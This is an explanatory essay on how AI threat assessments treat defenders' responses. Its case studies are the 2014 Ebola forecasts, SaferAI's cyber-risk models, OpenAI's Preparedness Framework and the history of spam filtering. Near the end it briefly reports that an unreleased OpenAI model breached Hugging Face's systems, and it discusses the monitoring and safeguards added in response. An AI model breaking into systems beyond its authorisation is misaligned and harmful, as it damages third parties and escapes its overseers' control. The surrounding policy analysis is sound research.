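# How AI threat assessments should account for human countermeasures

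## What does it mean to hold defenders fixed?

A threat assessment estimates how much harm a new capability could do. Since large language models came into wide use, AI developers and outside researchers have written such assessments about fraud, hacking and other misuse of AI. Many assessors make the fixed-defender assumption, which is that attackers will improve while everyone else stays as they are today. They do so because they usually know much more about the attacker's side. Tests can show what a new tool does for an attacker, often before anyone has attacked with it. It is harder to find out how the targets will respond, because most of them have not started yet.

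A defender is anyone who can act to reduce the harm, including people outside security. Examples are a software firm that fixes a flaw, a clerk who phones to confirm an invoice before paying it, a profession that rewrites its code of conduct, and a parliament that changes the law. A countermeasure is any change they make to technology, behaviour, rules or institutions that reduces the harm.

### The four factors

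A threat model is a stated causal path from a capability or an actor to a harm. It can be a bare story: a thief uses a chatbot to write a convincing email from a company's bank, an employee types a password into a false login page, and the thief empties the account. To put a number on the story, an assessor can multiply four quantities, as Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do for AI-assisted cyberattacks:

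*expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success*

In an invented example, 100 email fraudsters each send 5,000 messages a year, one message in a thousand succeeds, and each success costs the victim $2,000. The expected harm is $1 million. If AI lets each fraudster send twice as many messages and makes each message twice as likely to succeed, those increases are the uplift, and expected harm rises to $4 million. Holding defenders fixed means using $4 million as the estimate, without adjusting it for how defenders might respond.

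But defenders can change all four factors. Arrests and sanctions reduce the number of actors. An email provider that closes abusive accounts reduces the number of attempts. Filters, a second login step and staff training lower the chance of success, and a bank that holds large transfers for a day limits the damage. If filters halve the success rate and the bank's delay halves the average loss, the harm returns to $1 million. This is the residual harm, and an assessment should add to it the price of the filters and the inconvenience of delayed transfers. The fraudsters may also change their method, for example by telephoning instead of writing. Because of such counter-adaptation, a single calculation is rarely enough.

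A defence in a model can also be exogenous or endogenous. An exogenous defence is a value that the modeller picks, such as a filter that stops 90 percent of messages however many are sent. The modeller can let it improve by a point a year and it is still exogenous, because nothing in the model causes the improvement. An endogenous response arises because of the threat. For example, losses mount, customers complain, and the bank buys a better filter. To include this, the modeller has to derive the filter from the losses. The modeller also needs an adaptation lag, which is the time from the threat's arrival to a named stage of the response, such as the first filter that works or the point at which most banks have one. If attacks double, the harm doubles under an exogenous defence, but it may rise by much less under an endogenous one, after a bad period whose length depends on the lag. An assessor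 who carefully measures today's defences and enters them as exogenous values has therefore still held defenders fixed.

### Warnings and predictions

A fixed-defender estimate can be a sound account of what would happen if nobody acted. The philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, calls this a warning. He reserves "prediction", in the pure sense, for what a person would bet on, all things considered. A warning and a prediction about the same threat can differ by a factor of twenty without either being wrong, and readers can't tell from the number alone which one they are seeing.

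The Ebola epidemic in West Africa shows how large the difference can get. It is a simpler case than fraud because no human attacker was adapting to each countermeasure. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014), published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in September 2014, extended the trend of late August. It projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 if nobody added to the control measures and communities did not change their behaviour. Multiplying by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases gave 1.4 million.

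Their spreadsheet sorted patients into three groups: those in a treatment unit or hospital, those at home or in the community under precautions that included safe burial, and those at home with no effective isolation. Patients in these groups infected an average of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.3 people a day, respectively, for six days. A patient without effective isolation therefore infected 1.8 people, and a patient in either of the first two groups infected fewer than 0.2. The team's scenario for Liberia began with 18 percent of patients in the first two groups. At that share, each patient infects about 1.5 people on average and the epidemic grows. If the share rises to 70 percent, the average drops to about 0.65 and the epidemic dies out.

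Even in this hopeful scenario, behaviour did not respond to the epidemic. Meltzer and colleagues raised the share of isolated patients on dates they had chosen, regardless of the number of cases. *Modelling the Role of Human Behaviour in Ebola Virus Disease* instead lets rising case numbers drive the change in behaviour. Its model closely fits the case curves for Liberia and Sierra Leone, but overshoots them when the change in behaviour is made slow and ineffective.

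The CDC did not expect half a million cases. The paper's abstract describes the higher projections as "very unlikely" once governments had put the planned measures in place and sustained them. The agency's director, Tom Frieden, told reporters that the model was meant to show the consequences of inaction, and added, "I'm confident the most dire projections will not come to pass" (National Geographic, 2014). The 1.4 million figure was a warning, and Frieden expected fewer cases, though he didn't say how many.

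He was right. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had together reported 22,092 cases by 25 January 2015, according to *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2015), and the projection did not include Guinea. CDC's *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2016) gives a final count of 24,802 cases for Liberia and Sierra Leone. The comparable projection is 550,000, since it also counts reported cases, and it is about 22 times the final count.

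### How much of the gap belongs to the response

Between August and January, Liberia declared a state of emergency, teams in protective clothing took over burials, and thousands of treatment beds opened across the region. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, reports that ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion in aid by March 2015. Ordinary people also changed their behavior. *Spatial model of Ebola outbreaks contained by behavior change* cites a finding that, among people who caught the disease after going to a funeral, the proportion who had touched the corpse fell significantly after October 2014. It adds that a moderate reduction in transmission was enough to stop the spread, because each patient initially infected only 1.2 to 2.2 others.

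The dates make it hard to credit all this effort with averting half a million cases. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compares the agency's projection with the cases each country had reported by 27 December. CDC had projected 226,000 cases for Liberia, which reported 8,012, and 7,600 for Sierra Leone, which reported 9,409. The entire shortfall was in Liberia, where weekly cases had peaked in mid-September, about a week before the projection came out. GBH's *What Should Liberia Do With Its Empty Ebola Treatment Units* (2015) reports that the treatment units the US military built there opened only after cases had started to drop steeply, and that some never received a patient. Tolbert Nyenswah, who led the Liberian government's response, still defended the units, saying that when construction started, they were what Liberia had asked for.

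So whatever turned the epidemic in Liberia had begun earlier and was mostly local. Funk, Ciglenecki and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes*, tried to separate the causes in Lofa County, where health workers moved patients from a crowded 10-bed centre into a new 100-bed one on 10 August. They fitted a model to the admissions and reran it with one change removed at a time. In the model, there would have been 4.7 times as many cases with only 10 beds, and 1.9 times as many if people had kept seeking care no more often than at the start. The 95 percent intervals run from 1.1 to 59 and from 1.0 to 109, so the two changes could have contributed in almost any proportion. Much of the rise in care-seeking also seems to have come before the health-promotion campaign began, though the model could not have shown care-seeking rising and then falling.

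In Sierra Leone, the estimate of how many cases the response prevented depends on the baseline. Measured against the CDC's projection, the response had prevented none by the end of December. Better reporting explains some of this, since the CDC had by then cut its multiplier for unreported cases there from 2.5 to 2. Yet Kucharski, Camacho and colleagues, in *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone*, estimated that the extra treatment beds alone averted 56,600 cases up to early February, and would have averted 12,500 more if they had come a month sooner. Their baseline removed only the beds and let transmission outside the treatment centres fall as it actually had. If they had held that transmission at its early level, as a strict fixed-defender model would, the number averted would have been, in their words, "extremely large". They doubted that transmission would have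 stayed at that level, because people in past outbreaks had changed their behaviour without outside help.

Part of the gap between forecast and actual cases would have existed without any countermeasures. In *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017) examined case counts by district and found that growth was slower than exponential from early on. This was true even in Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably started, before any large intervention. One reason was that people took their own precautions. Another was that Ebola spreads mostly within families, so a chain of infection soon runs short of new people to infect. This second effect would have slowed the epidemic even if nobody had responded to it.

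Nobody can turn this into percentages. The organised response very probably prevented tens of thousands of cases, and perhaps many more, but the full half million is an artefact of the baseline. Rivers (2014), in *Ebola*, argued on behalf of a group of modellers that projections like this one had helped to inspire the international effort. That may well be true of the later aid, but it cannot explain the peak in Liberia, which came before that aid. In a threat model, though, the family that took a sick relative to the treatment centre in July is as much a defender as the donor who paid for the beds, because both acted in response to the epidemic.

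### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert thinks people make the CDC's kind of projection all the time and then forget that it is conditional. He argues that we too often assume others will sleepwalk into a disaster, and he calls this sleepwalk bias. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a bloody revolution, forecasts of environmental ruin and exhausted resources, and the Y2K computer fault.

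He proposes two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it. The second is that speakers slide between warning and prediction, often without noticing. They have some reason to do this, because everyone knows that some action will follow, so "disaster if nobody acts" alarms people less than "disaster is likely". The resulting mixture is too pessimistic as a prediction.

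Readers of the post replied that its examples were selected. One gave counterexamples. Diplomats had more than a month to resolve the crisis that led to the First World War, and they failed. Before the financial crisis of 2008, people trusted the monetary authorities to keep such problems under control. Another reader said the only proper test is a representative sample of predictions and warnings, with a record of how each turned out, which is hard to assemble. A third quoted the cartoonist Scott Adams, who held that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming, and who cited the nuclear war that never happened as an example. Someone objected that the Soviet Union's collapse was a general surprise, so it didn't show people foreseeing a disaster and averting it.

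Schubert answered that he had claimed only that people on average expect more sleepwalking than there is, not that it never occurs. He also questioned whether the counterexamples were mistaken forecasts rather than simply disasters. The answer is fair, but it leaves the claim about averages with little evidence. The closest thing to a proper sample again comes from Ebola. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, collected the published forecasts and found 22 models that assumed no response beyond what was already in place. Eighteen of them overestimated the number of cases. Forecasts that included some way of restraining growth had far smaller errors. This supports Schubert, though all 22 models concern one epidemic, and some of the overestimate came from the shape of the growth curve rather than from underestimating how people would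 respond.

The more useful part of his post is a passage that he added after the exchange, on when people really do fail to act. He thought sleepwalking more likely under five conditions:

1. The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
2. It is unclear whether it will happen at all, or the people who could act cannot easily observe it. He names the financial crisis here and, possibly, artificial general intelligence.
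3. People can see it, but it is not vivid enough, above all to voters, to displace more immediate concerns, as with climate change.
4. Conflict or free-riding gets in the way. The First World War is his example of conflict, and climate change of free-riding.
5. The problem turns out to be technically harder than it first looked.

The first three conditions concern noticing the danger in time, and the others concern being able to act on it. Lofa County met the second condition for a while. After a handful of cases in March and early April 2014, Ebola disappeared from the county until June, and most residents doubted that it was there at all. In July, as cases climbed, an outreach team had to withdraw from a community that responded with violence. Schubert guesses that people distinguish too little between threats that meet these conditions and threats that don't. He thinks they expect a moderate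 amount of sleepwalking everywhere, so they overestimate it for most threats and underestimate it for some.

### Two opposite errors

An assessor who assumes that nobody responds will overstate the harm from any threat that people can see and have the means to reduce. The projection of 226,000 cases in Liberia is sound as a warning but far too high to use as a forecast, and a government that plans by such a number risks building hospitals it won't need.

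The opposite error is to assume that somebody will always respond, without considering when. In Meltzer and colleagues' model, new cases peaked at 1,335 a day when the build-up of treatment beds started on 23 September, and at 4,178 when it started a month later. With a two-month delay, they had reached 10,184 a day by 20 January, when the calculation stopped. Trusting others to respond can also leave everyone with less reason to prepare, and Schubert himself cautioned that optimistic predictions may defeat themselves just as pessimistic ones do. The reader who brought up 2008 gave the example of a private trader who was sure that the authorities had solved recessions and so felt free to be as reckless as he liked.

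## How do current AI threat assessments treat defenders?

Both errors appear in published assessments of AI. Most assessors measure the attacker's gain in detail but give the defender little attention. In 2025, however, OpenAI removed persuasion from the short list of dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, arguing that much of the problem needs a society-wide response.

### From a benchmark score to an annual loss

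Some of the most detailed numbers come from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. In December 2025 its researchers published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, each covering one combination of attacker, target and method. All nine are built on the four factors of actors, attempts, chance of success and damage. One model covers ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, and another covers more capable attackers who disrupt infrastructure.

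Murray and colleagues first estimate the four factors for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI, drawing on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. They break each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. Because every step has to work, modest gains at each step compound. For example, if a hypothetical attack has three independent steps that each succeed half the time, one attempt in eight succeeds. If AI raises each step's success rate to 70 percent, about one in three does.

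As evidence of what AI can do, the team uses scores on two benchmarks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of flaws in real software for which companies had offered rewards. Experts estimate how much each factor would rise if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, in which every expert gives a most likely value and a confidence interval. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the nine risk models, in two rounds, and discussed their disagreements between rounds. To get more estimates, the team had language models play the experts, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible ones.

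The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies them to get a loss for the year, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible losses. The aim is to be able to say, for example, that if a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark, we can be 90 percent confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year.

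In seven of the nine models, the best AI of the time raised the expected loss above the baseline. The loss rose significantly again when AI was assumed to reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. All four factors contributed, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more. Of the 14 tactics in the catalogue, AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code there, and doing the final damage.

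The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attempts, than for probabilities, which cannot exceed one. They also varied more for harder benchmark tasks. The language models mostly gave lower estimates than the humans, and the gap was wider for harder tasks. So the largest loss estimates are also the least certain, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

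### Do attackers adopt AI first?

Current AI threat assessments include defenders in the baseline, because the success rates of past attacks depended on the filters, backups and staff that those attackers met. The assessments then change only the AI, without estimating how targets would respond as attacks multiplied. Experts may have allowed for that response when guessing a success rate, but the assessments don't record by how much.

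Murray and colleagues call their mappings from capability to risk "static" and count this as an advantage, since anyone can read off a new estimate when a better model appears. But the mappings have no input for the date or for how long defenders take to adapt. The same benchmark score therefore gives the same estimated loss whether criminals get the capability next month or in four years, after banks and software firms have anticipated it.

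A common justification for leaving out defenders is that attackers adopt AI faster. This is partly true, since a criminal can try a new tool on the day it comes out, without a procurement department or a legal review, while a hospital may run software that its supplier stopped maintaining years ago. But if defenders trail attackers by two years, the estimate should show two bad years and then some improvement, whereas a model without defenders shows the bad years continuing indefinitely. The argument is also weakest where the losses are largest, because no AI could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks when the team ran its experiments, so defenders had at least some time to prepare for one that could. And many good countermeasures involve no AI, like the clerk's phone call to confirm an invoice.

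Defenders can also get the best tools before attackers do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced the company's first model able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said such a model required stronger safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and plans to widen access for "trusted defenders". If those plans work as intended, large security teams will have such tools before most criminals do.

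Defenders' head start may be short. In a cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI expects that capability at this level won't stay with a few American labs for long. Helen Toner calls roughly this period the adaptation buffer. Small organisations may not benefit from it, since a patch protects only those who install it. Whether attackers adopt first therefore depends on which attackers and defenders an assessor considers, so it is hard to justify assuming that either side adopts first in all nine scenarios.

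Leaving defenders out also makes the models harder to check. Murray and colleagues hope that cybersecurity teams will use their results to decide which protections to build first. If the teams do this well, losses will be lower than the estimates. Murray and colleagues' method paper proposes that someone should review a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly loss figures stay flat. That rule is sensible, but losses could stay flat either because the experts overestimated how much AI helps attackers or because they were right and defenders responded. To tell these apart, a reviewer needs a record of what defenders did in the meantime.

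### The five criteria at OpenAI

OpenAI takes a different approach, and puts no dollar figure on the expected harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company decides which capabilities could lead to severe harm, tests its models for them, and requires safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Severe harm means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. At a "High" threshold the safeguards must be in place before release, and at a "Critical" one already during development. Since April 2025 OpenAI has tracked a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

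1. **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** A plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale just described.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could currently bring about the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost, with tools that existed without frontier AI. The framework gives the tools of 2021 as the example.
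5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it.

Three capabilities currently qualify: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The first three criteria largely leave open how to account for defenders. A causal path can be plausible even if someone is likely to block it. The "measurable" criterion applies to the AI, and OpenAI does not require a matching measurement of the defences the AI would meet.

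Under "net new", OpenAI compares an attacker using frontier AI with one using tools from 2021. The fixed date is useful because if OpenAI compared each model only with the best one already on sale, every release would seem to add little, and a large danger could build up in small steps. But if hospitals improve their security until nobody can break in with 2021 tools, an AI-assisted break-in that previously did not count as net new now does, even though the hospitals are safer. This is reasonable for measuring how much AI adds, but it does not show how much harm remains. A defence that also stops the AI-assisted attacker matters only under "plausible" or "severe", where OpenAI does not say how to count it.

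The "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion comes closest to accounting for defenders. An assessor who applies it strictly selects exactly the threats for which assuming that defenders won't adapt causes the least error, because a response after the event would come too late. Schubert's first condition for sleepwalking, that a catastrophe happens too fast for anyone to react, is nearly the same.

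Harm can meet the criterion by being either immediate or irreparable, which makes it much looser than requiring both. A cyberattack on a power company causes immediate harm, but engineers can often restore the supply. The lower of the two cybersecurity thresholds covers models that could upset the current balance between offence and defence by greatly increasing the volume of existing kinds of attack. Defenders can usually see and respond to such an increase. The criterion also doesn't account for responses before the event. An irreparable catastrophe may follow years of smaller incidents that gave people time to prevent it.

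OpenAI assesses only its own defences in detail. Its staff write a report on each set of safeguards, with evidence that they work and an assessment of the remaining risk. They must consider whether users could trick the model into helping, and whether monitors would catch misuse in time. They also look at what other AI developers have released. There is no such report for outside defenders. At the cybersecurity and biological thresholds, the framework commits OpenAI to contributing to better cyberdefence tools and pandemic preparedness, but does not estimate how much this would reduce the harm.

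### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The framework's first version covered persuasion, with a Critical threshold for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interests. According to the April 2025 change log, OpenAI instead addresses persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

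OpenAI did not specify which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Its framework states only that these risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", in a sentence that also refers to its definition of severe harm. It adds that many of the problems need solutions at a "systemic or societal level". OpenAI's examples of its own contribution are its work with C2PA, an industry group that develops a standard for recording where media came from, and its support for state legislation on the same subject in Florida and California.

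The criteria can support removing persuasion, since influence campaigns usually take time and opponents, journalists and platforms can answer them. But OpenAI gave no estimate of how fast or how well society would respond. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi granted that many aspects of persuasion call for a societal response, but denied that this relieved the company of responsibility. He argued that no such response could cope with persuasion at the old Critical level, even if people knew about it in advance. Fortune (2025) reported that other critics also singled out the removal, while some experts praised the update for its clearer risk categories.

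Nobody has shown that a model could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, so his argument concerns a hypothetical system, but it is still a good reason to keep the test. OpenAI could have continued to measure persuasion while expecting society to handle the milder forms, and used the results to check whether relying on society was becoming riskier.

OpenAI has since addressed persuasion again in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). It published the document in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI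 estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and would rather monitor use after release than test models beforehand. This approach relies on adaptation, and works if the monitors notice manipulation early and little lasting damage happens before somebody acts.

OpenAI plans to revise the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the revision in August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still uses the same three tracked categories.

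The August announcement also gives a rare account of a defender adapting and what that required. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and extended its monitoring. It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. An assessor who assumed that OpenAI's safeguards would stay at their April 2025 level would have missed these changes. But OpenAI had said in the April 2025 version of its framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have reached that level, and the update was still unfinished when it announced these changes eleven days later.

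### Assessments that start from the defences

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of "marginal risk", the risk that a technology adds to what people could already do. The test is for AI models that anyone can download and modify. An assessor names the threat, describes the risk and defences that exist without such models, presents evidence of what the models add, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

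OpenAI's framework uses the phrase "marginal risk" differently, as the heading for a provision that allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

Two of the questions in the test by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues concern defenders, and their worked examples show why these questions help. A company can run an automated search for software flaws on its own products and repair what it finds, but a victim of fake sexual images has no comparable way to use the image tool in self-defence. A benchmark of the AI's skill could not reveal this difference. However, the test's phrase "how easily" does not account for timing, since a defence may be easy in principle and still take a decade to reach most of the people who need it. The answers also go out of date. An assessor who looked at flaw-finding in early 2024 saw far weaker models than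 Astra.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. The definition focuses on what people other than the AI's developer can do, and leaves out training the model to refuse and restricting who can get it. The paper groups responses by where they interrupt the path to harm: avoidance makes the harmful use less likely, defence stops that use from causing harm, and remedy limits the damage after some harm has occurred.

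For email fraud, prosecuting fraudsters is avoidance, a filter is defence, and a bank's recovery of a stolen payment is remedy. These groups correspond quite well to the four factors: avoidance reduces the number of actors and attempts, defence lowers the chance of success, and remedy reduces the damage per success. An assessor can use the groups to look for gaps. For example, OpenAI's fifth criterion is mostly about remedy, so a threat that meets it may still leave plenty of scope for avoidance and defence.

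Bernardi and colleagues also describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies and assesses a risk, chooses a response, and carries it out, then starts over as capabilities and their uses change. They call the ability to run this cycle resilience. Each stage takes time, and a delay in any one delays protection. A government may know about a fraud for years before it chooses a rule, and a company may buy a filter long before installing it everywhere.

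Resilience is harder to measure than to describe. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) borrows methods from research on other hazards and proposes country-level indicators of a society's vulnerability, its ability to cope with the resources it has, and its ability to adapt. A country can cope well but adapt slowly. For example, generous fraud compensation helps a country cope with a wave of scams, but it may slow adaptation if it removes the pressure on banks to improve their checks.

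Such indicators would fill only part of the gap in the SaferAI models and in OpenAI's "measurable" criterion, because a high score for adaptive capacity does not show how many months most firms will take to fix a particular flaw. More specific measures would be easier to use, such as the share of companies that install urgent patches within a week. The method in Murray and colleagues' paper allows estimates to depend on several forms of evidence, and its arithmetic would allow an assessor to add evidence about defences to the benchmark scores.

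### Is it cautious to hold defenders fixed?

People who think assessors underrate adaptation can point to the Ebola forecasts that assumed no further response, most of which were too high. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that email filters, browsers and operating systems, which their makers have been strengthening for years, are better placed than a language model to catch email fraud. The model often can't distinguish a marketing email from a fraudulent one, because the difference lies in what the sender does with it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an assessor who tests only the AI leaves out much of the system that determines the harm.

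A developer deciding whether to release a model may still want a risk estimate that holds defenders fixed, because it can't test ten thousand hospitals the way it can test its own model. It also has a commercial interest in believing that other people will cope, and the treatment of persuasion shows how easily a company can invoke society's response without estimating it. Holding defenders fixed removes that temptation. Overestimating a threat to thousands of lives also does less harm than underestimating it, since the usual result is a delayed product or an expensive safeguard rather than deaths.

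These are good reasons when the decision concerns one model and one grave threat. They are much weaker for comparing threats, which Murray and colleagues' method paper lists as a benefit of quantifying them. Suppose that two threats would each cause $10 billion of harm a year against today's defences. Software firms can cut the first by 90 percent after one year, and nobody can reduce the second. Over five years, the first costs $14 billion, excluding the price of the fix, and the second costs $50 billion. The fixed-defender estimate is $50 billion for both. An engineer's safety margin is useful because its size is known, but here the margin is large for one threat and zero for the other. A government that divided its budget by these estimates would spend too much on the first threat, which was going to shrink.

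Defences can also become weaker than they are today. Security staff leave, firms cancel services to save money, and attackers learn what a filter looks for. A cautious assessor therefore has to consider defences getting worse as well as staying the same. Under OpenAI's governance framework, when the company accepts a risk, it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. The company could list among those conditions the outside defences that a release depends on, each with a date by which it has to be working.

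## How did email adapt to spam?

Spam is unsolicited email sent indiscriminately, usually to advertise or defraud. Spammers and the people who run email have been adapting to each other for about thirty years, which makes spam a good test of the fixed-defender assumption. In 1998, spam made up roughly 10 percent of all email, or one message for every nine legitimate ones. By early 2007 it made up as much as 80 percent, or four for every legitimate one, a 36-fold increase in spam per legitimate message. People kept using email, and fewer of them called spam a big problem in 2007 than in 2003. An analyst who foresaw the increase in 1998 but assumed that defences would stay the same would have expected people to give up on email.

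### Blocklists and botnets

The first known case of spam dates from 1978, when the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation announced a new machine to more than 400 users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1994 the law firm Canter & Siegel advertised its immigration services in over six thousand newsgroups, the public discussion boards of the time. According to *The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019), both senders suffered because users saw the messages as gross violations of the network's code of conduct. Canter & Siegel went out of business. Shaming works when everyone knows who the sender is, but by 1995 anyone could buy software for sending bulk email, and its users were harder to find.

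In *Spam!*, Cranor and LaMacchia (1998) reviewed the countermeasures proposed by then. The simplest were already coming into use, while some of the more extreme could have required dramatic changes to how people communicate electronically.

Shared blocklists were among the simple defenses. Every computer that sends mail over the internet has an IP address, a numerical address that it can't easily hide from the computer it connects to. A blocklist's operator collects addresses that have sent spam. When a mail server receives a new connection, it looks up the address and, if the address is listed, refuses the mail without reading it. One victim's report can therefore protect every provider that uses the list. Some servers added a milder test called greylisting, which rejects the first message from a doubtful source but accepts a second attempt. Ferrara explains that this worked because spammers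 rarely tried again.

Operators updated most blocklists hourly, and spammers exploited the delay. Some acquired enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before it was blocked, then moved to another. Blocklists also stopped legitimate mail when an honest sender inherited a blocked address or shared one with a spammer.

From about 2003 spammers increasingly used botnets, networks of other people's computers controlled by malicious software. Specialists infected the machines and rented them out, in at least one case for $3 per computer per month. Blocklists work best against addresses used only by spammers, but most of a botnet's addresses belong to households that also send ordinary mail. One internet provider tried to stop its customers' computers from sending mail directly. Spammers then routed their outgoing traffic through other machines so that the mail still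 seemed to come from the blocked ones.

### Filters that learn

A spammer can keep changing addresses but still has to write something that persuades the reader. Learned filters analyze that text. The best-known kind, the naive Bayes filter, starts by counting how often each word occurs in messages that people have sorted as spam and in those they have sorted as legitimate.

Suppose, in an invented example, that the filter has seen 1,000 messages of each kind. "Free" occurs in 300 of the spam messages and 30 of the legitimate ones, so finding it multiplies the odds of spam by 10. "Guarantee" occurs in 100 and 5, which gives a factor of 20. "Tonight" is a word that people use with friends. It occurs in 2 and 40, which gives a factor of one-twentieth. If the filter starts from even odds, a message with "free" and "guarantee" scores

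*1 × 10 × 20 = 200 to 1, or a 99.5 percent probability of spam.*

If the spammer adds the word "tonight", the score becomes

*200 × 1/20 = 10 to 1, or about 91 percent.*

A filter that blocks only messages it rates as more than 99 percent likely to be spam will block the first message and deliver the second. The method is called "naive" because it multiplies the factors as if words occurred independently, which they don't, but the filter still sorts mail well.

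The threshold has to be high because blocking a legitimate message can do much more harm than letting spam through. Brunton's history *Spam* puts the time needed to refile one missed spam message at about four seconds, whereas a wrongly blocked message could be a job offer. This difference partly explains why learned filters spread slowly. The programmer Jason Rennie was sorting mail with naive Bayes in 1996, Microsoft researchers began work on learned filters around 1997, and several research papers followed, but widespread use came only after the programmer Paul Graham published the essay "A Plan for Spam" in 2002. One of the earlier systems wrongly caught 1.16 percent of legitimate messages, while Graham reported 0.03 percent for his own mail. Someone who gets 1,000 legitimate messages a month would lose about 12 a month at the first rate and about one every three months at the second.

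Brunton also credits the way Graham published. The essay was chatty, contained working code and invited readers to improve it. A group of programmers began discussing and correcting its mathematics almost at once. Graham soon counted more than 30 filters of this type.

The main advantage of filters that learned from examples over fixed rules was that they could be retrained. The designers of one early filter noticed that spam rarely had attachments, usually arrived at night and almost never came from university addresses, so they built these observations in. Within a few years all three were useless or misleading. SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, had a rule that counted a date in 2010 as a sign of spam because that year was far in the future when the rule was written. The rule was still in place when 2010 came.

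Even learned filters needed more and more fresh data. Microsoft trained its first one on mail that 20 users had sorted by hand, then didn't update it for many months, because words like "free" and "money" remained good indicators of spam. As such filters became common, spammers learned which words to avoid and which innocent ones to add. By early 2007 Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received.

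Hotmail's figures show that spammers adapted selectively. In 2003, 5 percent of the spam sent to Hotmail disguised words by writing letters as numerical codes, which a mail program displays as ordinary letters. Legitimate senders hardly ever do this, so it was easy to detect, and by 2004 the share had fallen to zero. Over the same period, the share that broke up words with invisible comments or tags rose from 7 to 15 percent. A word such as "free" still looked normal to the reader but reached the filter in fragments. There are many ways to do this, and some are difficult to detect.

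A longer exchange concerned pictures of text. Spammers put their pitch in an image on a website and linked to it from the message, so providers blocked most web images. Spammers then embedded the image in the message itself. When filter makers began to match copies of the same image, spammers randomised each copy or cut it into pieces that the mail program reassembled.

Spammers countered some techniques within a week of their going live at Hotmail, even though those techniques had worked well on a broad range of stored mail. Still, tests of old and new filters on old and new mail found no material difference in performance related to the age of the mail. Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. Spammers may have been rotating between tricks without making absolute progress. If so, a filter's success rate could stay roughly level for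 years only because somebody kept retraining it, and an assessor who treated that rate as a constant would overlook the retraining.

### Checking the sender

The original email system let anyone write any return address on a message. Sender authentication is a way of checking it, and three standards now do most of the work:

- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
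- **DKIM** adds a digital signature. The sender signs the message with a secret key, and the receiver checks it against a public key that the domain's owner has published.
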